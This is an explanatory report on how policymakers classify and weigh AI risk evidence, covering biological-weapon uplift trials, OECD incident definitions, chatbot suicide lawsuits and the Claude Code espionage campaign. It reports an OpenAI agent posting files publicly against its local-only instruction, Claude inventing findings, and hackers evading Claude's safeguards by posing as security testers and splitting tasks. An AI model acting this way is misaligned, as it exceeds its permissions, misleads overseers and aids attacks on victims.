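# How policymakers weigh documented but unrealised AI risks against waiting for incidents

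## The choice between acting on warnings and waiting for incidents

Policymakers often face AI risks that researchers have described and partly measured but that have not yet caused the damage people fear. Their evidence is a mixture of test results, company disclosures, expert surveys and accounts of near misses. Some officials want to act on this evidence, while others would rather wait until an incident, or a much better study, shows that the danger is real. They disagree most over general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task, because developers improve these systems faster than anyone can study their effects.

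### A risk on file: help with biological weapons

One fear is that an AI model could coach someone through laboratory work they could not otherwise do, and that they would use this help to make a biological weapon. No such attack is on the public record. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, says there is no public evidence of an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself) starting a bioweapons project or releasing a pathogen on its own.

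There is a good deal of evidence that AI models can provide expert knowledge of virology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could help a novice build a weapon, although none had shown that its model could.

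Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used the company's Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned the accounts but does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Tests had put its 2025 models well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the company can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

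People who have examined the five cases interpret them differently. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not take them as a sign that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes one outside expert who pointed out that nobody knows whether the research was for weapons, but who still found a military institution's involvement concerning. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of biosecurity preparedness under President Obama, told the newspaper that the findings gave real-world support to existing concerns. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believe that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three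 years. This figure measures expert opinion, and it combines those who see the danger now with those who only expect it.

The best experiment on novices looks more reassuring. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models with the safety filters off. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

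But finding no significant difference doesn't show that AI made no difference. Only nine people finished across both groups, so the figures are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it about two and a half times. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a credible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range leans towards some benefit but includes the possibility of no effect.

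The trial also tested last year's models, so its reassuring result may not apply to current ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that the models had often given wrong advice at a planning step that needed no manual skill, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. They suggest that a new trial could find a larger effect, but only running one can test that.

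Policymakers can require the safeguards that developers now apply voluntarily, fund defences, tighten control over laboratory materials, or wait for better evidence. Some governments have already acted. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which is made-to-order genetic material that someone building a biological weapon might want. Biosecurity experts gave the rules tempered praise, according to a news item in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

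### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. A government that acts too soon, they write, risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave its people exposed to serious harm. They were summarising the science for governments, and they neither take a side nor recommend a policy.

The choice is difficult partly because the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Developers also do not publish everything they know about their training data and internal tests. Tests before release are a poor guide to what a system will do once millions of people use it.

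The case for waiting is weaker in biology, where legal limits on research are a further obstacle to getting better evidence. An experiment in which people try to make a weapon with and without AI would settle whether AI helps, but researchers who ran it or published it might break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They instead measure performance on harmless stand-in tasks and argue about how far the results apply to real weapons. Waiting is useful only if better evidence is coming, and some of this evidence may never come unless an attack occurs.

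An official deciding whether to act on a warning can make two errors. The official can act on a false alarm (a false positive), imposing burdens to prevent a harm that was never going to happen, or miss a real danger (a false negative) and leave people exposed to it. As in medical testing, with a given body of evidence, a stricter standard of proof produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and a looser standard does the reverse. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and people may be exposed in the meantime.

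Policymakers could misread the evidence on biology in either direction. If they took the novice trial as proof of safety, they would risk missing a danger, because so few participants finished and the models have since improved. They would also risk a false alarm if they treated the five Anthropic cases as proof of weapons work, which Anthropic itself does not claim.

"Ineffective interventions" include not only responses to false alarms but also rules that address a real danger and do nothing to reduce it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of current rules that decide which models need extra risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. A legislature that acted early on that measure may have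 been right about the risk but chosen a poor way to identify the models that pose it.

The errors also differ in how people find out about them. A missed danger eventually leads to an incident, though investigators may struggle to trace the cause. People may never discover that a warning was a false alarm, because if a government requires safeguards and no attack follows, they cannot tell from that alone whether the safeguards worked or nobody was going to attack. Advocates of early action and advocates of a high standard of evidence disagree mainly about how to weigh the harm from one error against the harm from the other.

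### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Officials debating whether to act on warnings or wait for incidents will soon misunderstand each other if one uses "incident" to mean a death and another uses it to mean a worrying test result. In May 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, published a common vocabulary in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). Its definitions start from whether harm has happened.

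An **AI incident** is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm must fall into at least one of four categories:

- harm to the health of a person or group, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes the financial and electoral systems;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
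- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss counted as harm to property.

The definition is broad. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, and "development" means that an incident can occur before the public uses a system, for instance if a company infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

A **serious AI incident** is one that causes death or serious harm to health, a serious violation of rights, serious harm to property, communities or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A week-long power cut that engineers then repair might not count as irreversible, but any deaths it caused would still make the incident serious. Perset and Aranda accept that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. They also accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

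An **AI hazard** is an event or circumstance in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The four categories of harm are the same, but the harm has not happened. A **near miss**, an event that luck or a safeguard kept from causing harm, counts as a hazard. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a possible example. A group of OpenAI's agents was told to complete a workbook using only local files. When the agents had trouble sharing the files, one of them put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link. Whether that was a near miss depends on what was in the files and who could have found them.

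Most of the difficulty comes from the word "plausibly". The definition sets no minimum probability, so a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance could both qualify. It also sets no limit on the time or the number of further steps between the event and the harm. Two regulators could therefore apply the definition correctly and disagree about the five cases that Anthropic disclosed. One could record them as hazards because the scientists were using capable models on dangerous biology and had evaded the company's access controls. The other could decline because the work may have been legitimate research and nobody has shown a path from it to a weapon.

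Judgements of plausibility also change with the evidence. The novice trial made the route from chatbot to weapon look less plausible, and the reanalysis nine months later made it look more plausible, though the underlying event had not changed. The looseness of the definitions is partly deliberate. According to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's plain-language companion to the definitions, the drafters wanted regulators in different countries to share reference points but still decide which incidents and hazards to address. As a result, two countries can use the same terms and keep rather different lists of incidents and hazards.

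**Risk** is a separate idea, which Perset and Aranda treat as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. The simplest such function multiplies the two. Suppose an attack would kill a million people. If its probability is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year; if it is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 10. An official who cannot tell which probability is closer to the truth does not have a usable estimate of the risk.

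In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) reserve the word "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm, its severity or both. They argue that governments must still make decisions in these cases, because businesses and public services are already adopting AI. They recommend putting more effort into reducing vulnerabilities and limiting the spread of harm, which does not require a precise forecast. This advice seems right for measures that help against many threats at once, but it is less useful to an official deciding whether to approve one particular restriction.

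### Who produces the evidence

Developers usually see a problem first because they test their own models and can watch how customers use them, but they have commercial reasons to withhold some of what they learn. Institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation give governments their own technical expertise for evaluating models and setting standards. Independent researchers, including academics, run controlled experiments like the novice trial and check one another's conclusions. Expert panels review the accumulated research; the one that advised Bengio and colleagues has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Registers collect individual events into searchable lists, and the best known are the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AI Incident Database. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*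 (Santoro, 2026) mentions both.

An official who receives all this material first has to separate sourced warnings, which are traceable claims that a harm could happen, from proven events, whose facts and link to an AI system others can check. The official can then use scientific assessments to judge how far research supports a warning. Next, a disputed case, such as the 2026 breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents, shows how much can depend on how a single event is interpreted. After that, the official can enter warnings and events in a register, decide whether companies must report before anyone has confirmed harm, and work out what the resulting counts and trends mean. These steps have to come before the official can compare the drawbacks of acting now with those of waiting and choose a measure that the evidence supports.

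## How to tell a sourced warning from a proven event

An official assessing a claim about AI has to answer two questions that people often confuse, whether the source is reliable and whether the harm has happened. A careful experiment can produce a well-sourced warning about something that has never occurred, and the public can learn of a real break-in from an account that nobody outside one company can check. An official who asks only whether a claim is "credible" may record the experiment as an event and dismiss the break-in.

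### A procedure for classifying a claim

1. Write the claim as a sentence that names the AI system, what it did and whom it harmed, then split it if it contains several claims. "A foreign state used AI to break into 30 organisations" is at least four: who was behind it, how much the AI did, how many targets there were and how many break-ins worked.
2. Trace each claim to whoever observed the facts first-hand. Ten news stories about one company's announcement still have only one witness behind them.
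3. Judge that witness. How could they know, and has anyone without a stake been able to check?
4. Ask separately whether the harm has happened.
5. If it has, ask whether the AI system contributed, which usually means asking what would have happened without it.
6. Record the kind of evidence, along with any new finding that would change the entry.

With AI, the hardest part is judging how reliable the source is, because the developer often holds the only records and usually has something to gain from how people interpret them. That is a good reason to check a developer's claim, but it doesn't make the claim false, and critics can have motives too.

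### Kinds of evidence, from argument to established cause

Most of the evidence that officials receive falls into seven kinds. They are ordered by how far the harm has progressed from an idea to an actual event with a known cause. The order doesn't rank their quality, since a well-run test can deserve more trust than a badly reported accident.

A **theoretical argument** explains how a harm could happen. For biological weapons, the argument is that AI models contain a lot of virology knowledge that novices lack, so they could help novices do dangerous work. Arguments like this are useful for deciding what to test, but they cannot establish how likely the harm is. People tend to accept the conclusion if they find each step plausible. But if an argument has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three.

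Officials can learn what informed people expect from an **expert forecast**, which is useful when there is no better evidence, but it adds no new observations. Before Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial of novices, they could draw on a survey of subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction). The forecasters expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. They overestimated both groups and predicted an advantage for the AI group that did not appear. Officials can also easily mistake forecasters for independent witnesses, when most of them have read the same papers.

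A **laboratory demonstration** shows that something worked at least once, under conditions the researchers chose. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to build a system that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. An official can conclude from this that criminals could build something similar, but not that any have done so or would find it worth the trouble. The usual mistake is to treat such a demonstration as evidence that criminals are already using the technique.

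A **capability test** measures how a system performs on a set of tasks, so researchers can compare models or track them over time. The Associated Press (2025) reported on a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, of how three popular chatbots answer questions about suicide. The chatbots generally refused the most dangerous questions, such as requests for specific instructions, but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still harm someone. The study is good evidence of how the chatbots replied, but not of how their replies affected anyone. Officials can overestimate a model if its high score doesn't carry over to real use, or underestimate it if its score is low only because the testers failed to get the best out of it.

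In a **near miss**, part of the chain of events has happened outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used the company's Claude model against roughly 30 organisations and got into only a handful. The failed attempts show that someone had the motive, the access and a method that worked up to a point. They don't show how much damage a successful attempt would have done, or that the defences will hold next time, though people often read a near miss as proof that they will.

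A **harm with a disputed cause** has already happened, so nobody needs to argue about whether it is possible. Officials have grounds to help the victims, preserve the records and investigate, but they cannot yet count the case among the harms AI has caused. Holding back from that count can be hard, because people who are certain of a terrible loss can come to feel certain about its cause as well.

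A **harm with an established cause** supports the strongest claim, that a particular system contributed to a particular harm in a known way. Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer's records, the logs contain the command, and both parties agree on what happened. The incident would still provide little evidence about how often agents delete records, and none about biological weapons. It is a mistake to count only this kind of evidence, because for a rare catastrophe that means waiting until one happens.

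### What "could not rule out" means for biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. They include measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. The model had clearly outperformed the company's previous model in the relevant tests, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the need. Anthropic later explained that it worried the model might help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

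"Could not rule out" is a much weaker statement than "showed". Suppose a regulator would worry if a model at least doubled a novice's chance of success, and a study gives a range of plausible effects. The study rules out the worry if the whole range lies below a doubling, and shows that the worry is justified if the whole range lies above it. Hong and colleagues' range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes values on both sides of a doubling, so their study does neither, although it does make a tripling unlikely for the models they tested.

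The phrase can also mean very little, since a company that had run no tests could truthfully say that it could not rule out a danger. Anthropic's statement carries more weight because the company had tested the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and concluded that that model did not need the protections, so something had changed between the two models. But Anthropic was also deliberately acting early. It wrote that its policy lets it apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, and that doing so gave it time to test and refine the protections. The 2025 decision is therefore a sourced warning based on capability tests, not proof that chatbots can help a novice build a weapon.

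The main objection to such warnings is that many of the tests measure the wrong thing. They consist of written questions, often in technical language only an expert would use, whereas making a virus takes practical skill and weeks of work. A novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to find out whether high scores on such tests lead to success in the lab.

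The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

AI made no clear difference to how many people finished the core tasks, but it seemed to help with the early stages. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap like this about 6% of the time. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource,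 ahead of any single AI model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

This result weakens the inference from test scores to weapons, but it doesn't refute the developers' caution. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. They also warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Some of the study's limits instead make it understate the difficulty of a real attack, since participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory.

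A second study from the same month found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

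The two results don't conflict, because one concerns solving problems on a screen and the other concerns growing cells and viruses. An official should record them as separate claims. Zhang and colleagues have shown that AI greatly improves novices' answers to hard biology problems. Nobody has yet shown or ruled out that it lets novices complete the laboratory work. Neither study is evidence of whether the harm has happened.

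### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Deaths of people who had confided in a chatbot pose the opposite problem. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following spring. His parents sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety.

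OpenAI disputes this. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it.

The procedure separates three claims here. The death is certain, and both sides rely on the record of the conversations. They dispute whether the conversations contributed to the death, and neither side's best-known point settles that. A chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still reply harmfully at other moments. Someone already at risk might have died without the chatbot, or might have been especially susceptible to its influence. An investigator would need to see the whole chat history and know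 what else was happening in his life.

A lawsuit contains allegations, though news reports can make them look like findings. In Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents speak from personal knowledge about their own experiences and "upon information and belief" about everything else. The quoted phrase is standard legal wording for claims they believe and hope to prove. An official should record these claims as allegations, including those about what OpenAI's systems detected.

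A judge's early ruling can also be mistaken for proof. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output. At that stage, a court decides only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, not whether they are true.

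That decision is likely to depend on causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, makes this point about negligence and wrongful-death claims and says the results will probably depend on the facts of each case. Families might avoid some of the difficulty by arguing that the chatbot was a defective product, but courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product.

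Courts can reach verdicts on contested causes of this kind. In March 2026, Meta and YouTube lost a trial over claims that they had designed their services to hook young users. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*, considered what the verdict might mean for cases against AI companies. A verdict against a chatbot company would be stronger evidence than a complaint, because both sides would have tested the facts. It would still be a legal finding, and American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a lower bar than most scientists would set.

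More lawsuits do not necessarily strengthen the claim that a chatbot caused harm. In June 2026, Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice. The suit alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that the company's systems did not flag the conversations for human review. Reuters' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) counted 18 similar lawsuits in California. These are accusations, and their number depends partly on how many families find a lawyer.

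A death after chatbot use does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it, because so many people use AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If 10 in every 100,000 of them died by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 70,000 deaths. But if chatbots raised that rate by only 1%, another 700 people would die each year, and it might be impossible to identify them from their individual histories.

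For now, each case belongs in the category of harm with a disputed cause. The RAND study found weaknesses in how chatbots answer people who may be at risk. Officials can ask developers to fix those weaknesses before any verdict, because the test results alone are enough to support the request.

### The Claude Code campaign

Claude Code, an Anthropic product, lets the company's model write and run programs by itself. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. In November it published a report attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

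By Anthropic's account, the hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small tasks, each of which looked harmless, and used mostly standard open-source tools. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It also admitted that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

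Security specialists complained that they could check almost none of this. A report on a hacking group usually includes "indicators of compromise", such as web addresses and digital fingerprints of files, which other organisations can use to look for the same attacker on their own networks. The Stack quoted several specialists who pointed out that Anthropic had published none. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company also did not name the targets or explain how it had identified the hackers. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said he was not familiar with the report, but objected to "accusations made without evidence".

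Other critics attacked Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company was frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He may have been right about the motive, but that would not settle whether the break-ins happened, and Meta had its own interest in open models. The complaint about missing indicators is more useful because Anthropic could supply that evidence. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one from the security firm Volexity, which had published indicators for another group of suspected Chinese hackers a month earlier. Volexity also explained why it thought the hackers were using AI, and conceded that no single piece of evidence was conclusive.

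In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa found the 80–90% figure hard to accept because humans had to correct Claude's errors and supervise the critical decisions. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, found many details believable but thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated overall. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial and thought the novelty was that the AI largely coordinated them.

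Anthropic did not say exactly what the percentage measures, though it cited the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. In one example from its report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, Claude did between 86% and 99% of the work. Counting important decisions instead would give the humans a much larger share. Critics reject the figure and Anthropic stands by it, perhaps partly because they are measuring different things.

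Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, answered some of the criticism under oath before two congressional subcommittees in December 2025. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), records him saying that the company had notified the affected organisations and shared technical indicators with partners. Those organisations and partners may therefore be able to check parts of the account, but the public cannot. Graham repeated the 80–90% estimate and acknowledged that the company had not seen new methods of attack.

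The same hearing shows why officials should trace claims back to their origin. Graham's written testimony described the targets as about 30 systems belonging to foreign governments and global companies. Another witness wrote that they were "across the United States", and Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an AI-powered attack "against our country". Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, then described approximately 30 US targets. Some of the companies may well have been American, but Graham's testimony doesn't support that total. Retelling can also make a claim more cautious. The House Committee on Homeland Security called the operation "partially autonomous" in the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), whereas Anthropic had called it largely autonomous.

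Even a respected database may repeat an earlier report rather than independently confirm it. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques that security teams use widely, now has a page on the campaign. The page is a convenient summary but not a second source, because it cites the same single reference for every technique and its details closely match Anthropic's report.

Taken apart, the claim looks like this:

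| Part of the claim | Public evidence | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers misused Claude to attempt break-ins | Anthropic's account of its own records, repeated under oath | Well-placed witness with an interest |
| A handful of break-ins succeeded | Anthropic's investigation, with no named victims | Reported harm that the public cannot check |
| Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work | Anthropic's estimate, which outside experts doubt | Disputed, and poorly defined |
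| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | Anthropic's "high confidence", which China rejects | Attribution without published proof |

The campaign was probably real, but it is not a proven event because outsiders cannot check the harm. There is fairly good evidence that hackers can use AI in a real operation, whatever the exact percentage, but an official would need much more evidence to impose sanctions on China.

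Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) later matched the campaign to 30 known hacking techniques, which gives specialists more to examine but again comes from the company itself. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, which was more guarded than its 2025 wording. It also gave indicators of compromise for a different operation, which it linked to Russian espionage. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described how that operation stole data and delivered malware. Microsoft's account makes it much easier to believe that those break-ins happened, but outsiders still depend on Anthropic's logs to know how much of the work Claude did.

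## How scientific assessments turn studies and records into findings

After an official has separated warnings from events, someone must judge how well research supports each of them. Few ministries have staff who can keep up with the literature on fraud, virology and computer security, so governments ask groups of experts to read it and write a scientific assessment. The experts select, weigh and summarise existing studies and records rather than run new experiments, and a finding can change at each stage.

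### How experts produce an assessment

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes the first edition, published in January 2025, as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Mila is the Quebec research institute of Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report series.

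For the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues first narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. A writing team of more than 30 people drafted the chapters, and outside specialists commented on the early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to a group of senior researchers, the advisory panel of national nominees, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the chapters discuss.

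The writers adopted these reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate, but no reviewer had a veto. Bengio had final responsibility for the text. The writers used evidence published before December 2025 and made no policy recommendations.

The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reported that the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over strong objections from the United States. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Their mandate covers AI's risks, opportunities and impacts, but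 not its military uses.

The Panel worked much faster than Bengio's other team. Its members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa told reporters that they had written it in about a month and a half, using figures through May.

It is less clear how many members had to agree before a finding was included. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the content of its report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point, but it does not say how many members make a consensus "broad". Ressa made the rule sound stricter. She said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and called the result "the minimum we all agree on". A claim accepted by 35 of the 40 members could meet the report's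 standard but not Ressa's. Officials would be safer relying on the report's description and assuming that some members may reject any particular sentence.

Even unanimous agreement on a sentence would reveal little about the evidence for it. The Panel's executive summary links flattering, overly agreeable chatbots to severe mental health incidents, "including documented deaths". In the body of the report, the members explain that lawsuits allege chatbots contributed to such deaths, and describe one case from a mother's testimony to Congress. The cause of these harms is disputed, as it is in the death of Adam Raine. The National quoted the summary's sentence in full but did not mention the lawsuits. "Linked to" is accurate, but a reader could take it to mean anything from an alleged cause to a proven one.

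### From incident records to "weaponized at scale"

The 2026 Report's section on AI-generated content and crime shows how individual cases become a general finding. Suppose fraudsters clone an executive's voice and persuade an employee to send them money. The case enters the public record only if the company notices the fraud and admits it, and the press covers it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news reports, may then record it. Bengio and colleagues warn that embarrassment and fear of further harm keep many victims quiet, so the record that experts read is incomplete.

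The chapter charts the monitor's monthly count of events involving AI-generated content, which has risen significantly since 2021. It also cautions that good data on frequency and severity are scarce, which makes it hard to tell how much AI raises the overall risk. It then cites a survey, which doesn't depend on anyone reporting an incident. Of over 16,000 people surveyed in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. That is about 350 people in the sample alone, far more than a reader would guess from press stories.

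The chapter improves on the raw records in this respect, but it overstates the evidence for one statistic. According to the main text, "one study estimated" that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. The box of key points at the start of the section instead uses "studies show", which implies several studies and presents the estimate as a fact. Neither passage mentions when the researchers counted the videos or how they found them, although both could greatly affect the percentage.

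The executive summary reduces the whole section on harms from AI-generated media to two sentences. It calls the occurrence of these harms "well-documented" and repeats that data on their prevalence and severity are limited. It leaves out the rising count, which seems wise, since more coverage could raise it without any more crime. But the introduction cites these harms as an example of a risk with "robust empirical evidence", which is fair if the question is whether they happen but would mislead someone who wanted to know how common they are.

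Some of the coverage omitted this caution. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) opens with the claim that "deepfakes are weaponized at scale", although Bengio and colleagues had said that nobody could measure their scale well.

The UN Panel's report contains a similar change. The Panel writes in one passage that the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography are women, and in another that some 99% of deepfake *videos* target girls and women. The second claim is much broader because it also covers deepfakes of politicians, which the Panel discusses in its account of elections.

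### From a controlled test to "77% of vulnerabilities"

A finding about cyberattacks changed more. It began with the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in software. DARPA says the organisers inserted 70 flaws into 54 million lines of code for the final. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the seven finalists found 54 of them, or 77%, and repaired 43. In its own results, DARPA gives 54 as the total for all the competitors' systems. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

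| Where the finding appears | The claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest results | The finalists' systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws | |
| Main text of the chapter | One AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had introduced | A joint score became a single system's score |
| Key points of the chapter | An AI agent found 77% of vulnerabilities in real software and ranked in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams | The planting disappeared and a ranking appeared |
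| Executive summary | In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | The ranking disappeared |
| Intelligibberish | An AI agent found 77% of vulnerabilities in real software | The competition disappeared |

The chapter seems to misreport the contest. The 77% figure covers the planted flaws found by all the finalists combined, so a single system could have reached it only by finding every one of those flaws, and DARPA did not report that any system did. The "over 400 (mostly human) teams" in the ranking probably come from a different competition, because only 42 teams took part in the semi-final. When the Report launched, Vietnam Investment Review repeated the top-5% claim without giving any of the test conditions.

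The most important omission is that the organisers planted the flaws. They could calculate a percentage because they knew how many they had inserted. Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains, so nobody can calculate what share an AI system finds. The code also contained 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, but finding these does not show how many more remain.

This doesn't overturn the chapter's broader conclusion that AI is good at finding flaws. Bengio and colleagues have other evidence for it, including a serious flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent helped to find in a widely used database engine. But a minister who quoted the summary almost word for word and told parliament that AI can find 77% of the weaknesses in the country's software would be wrong.

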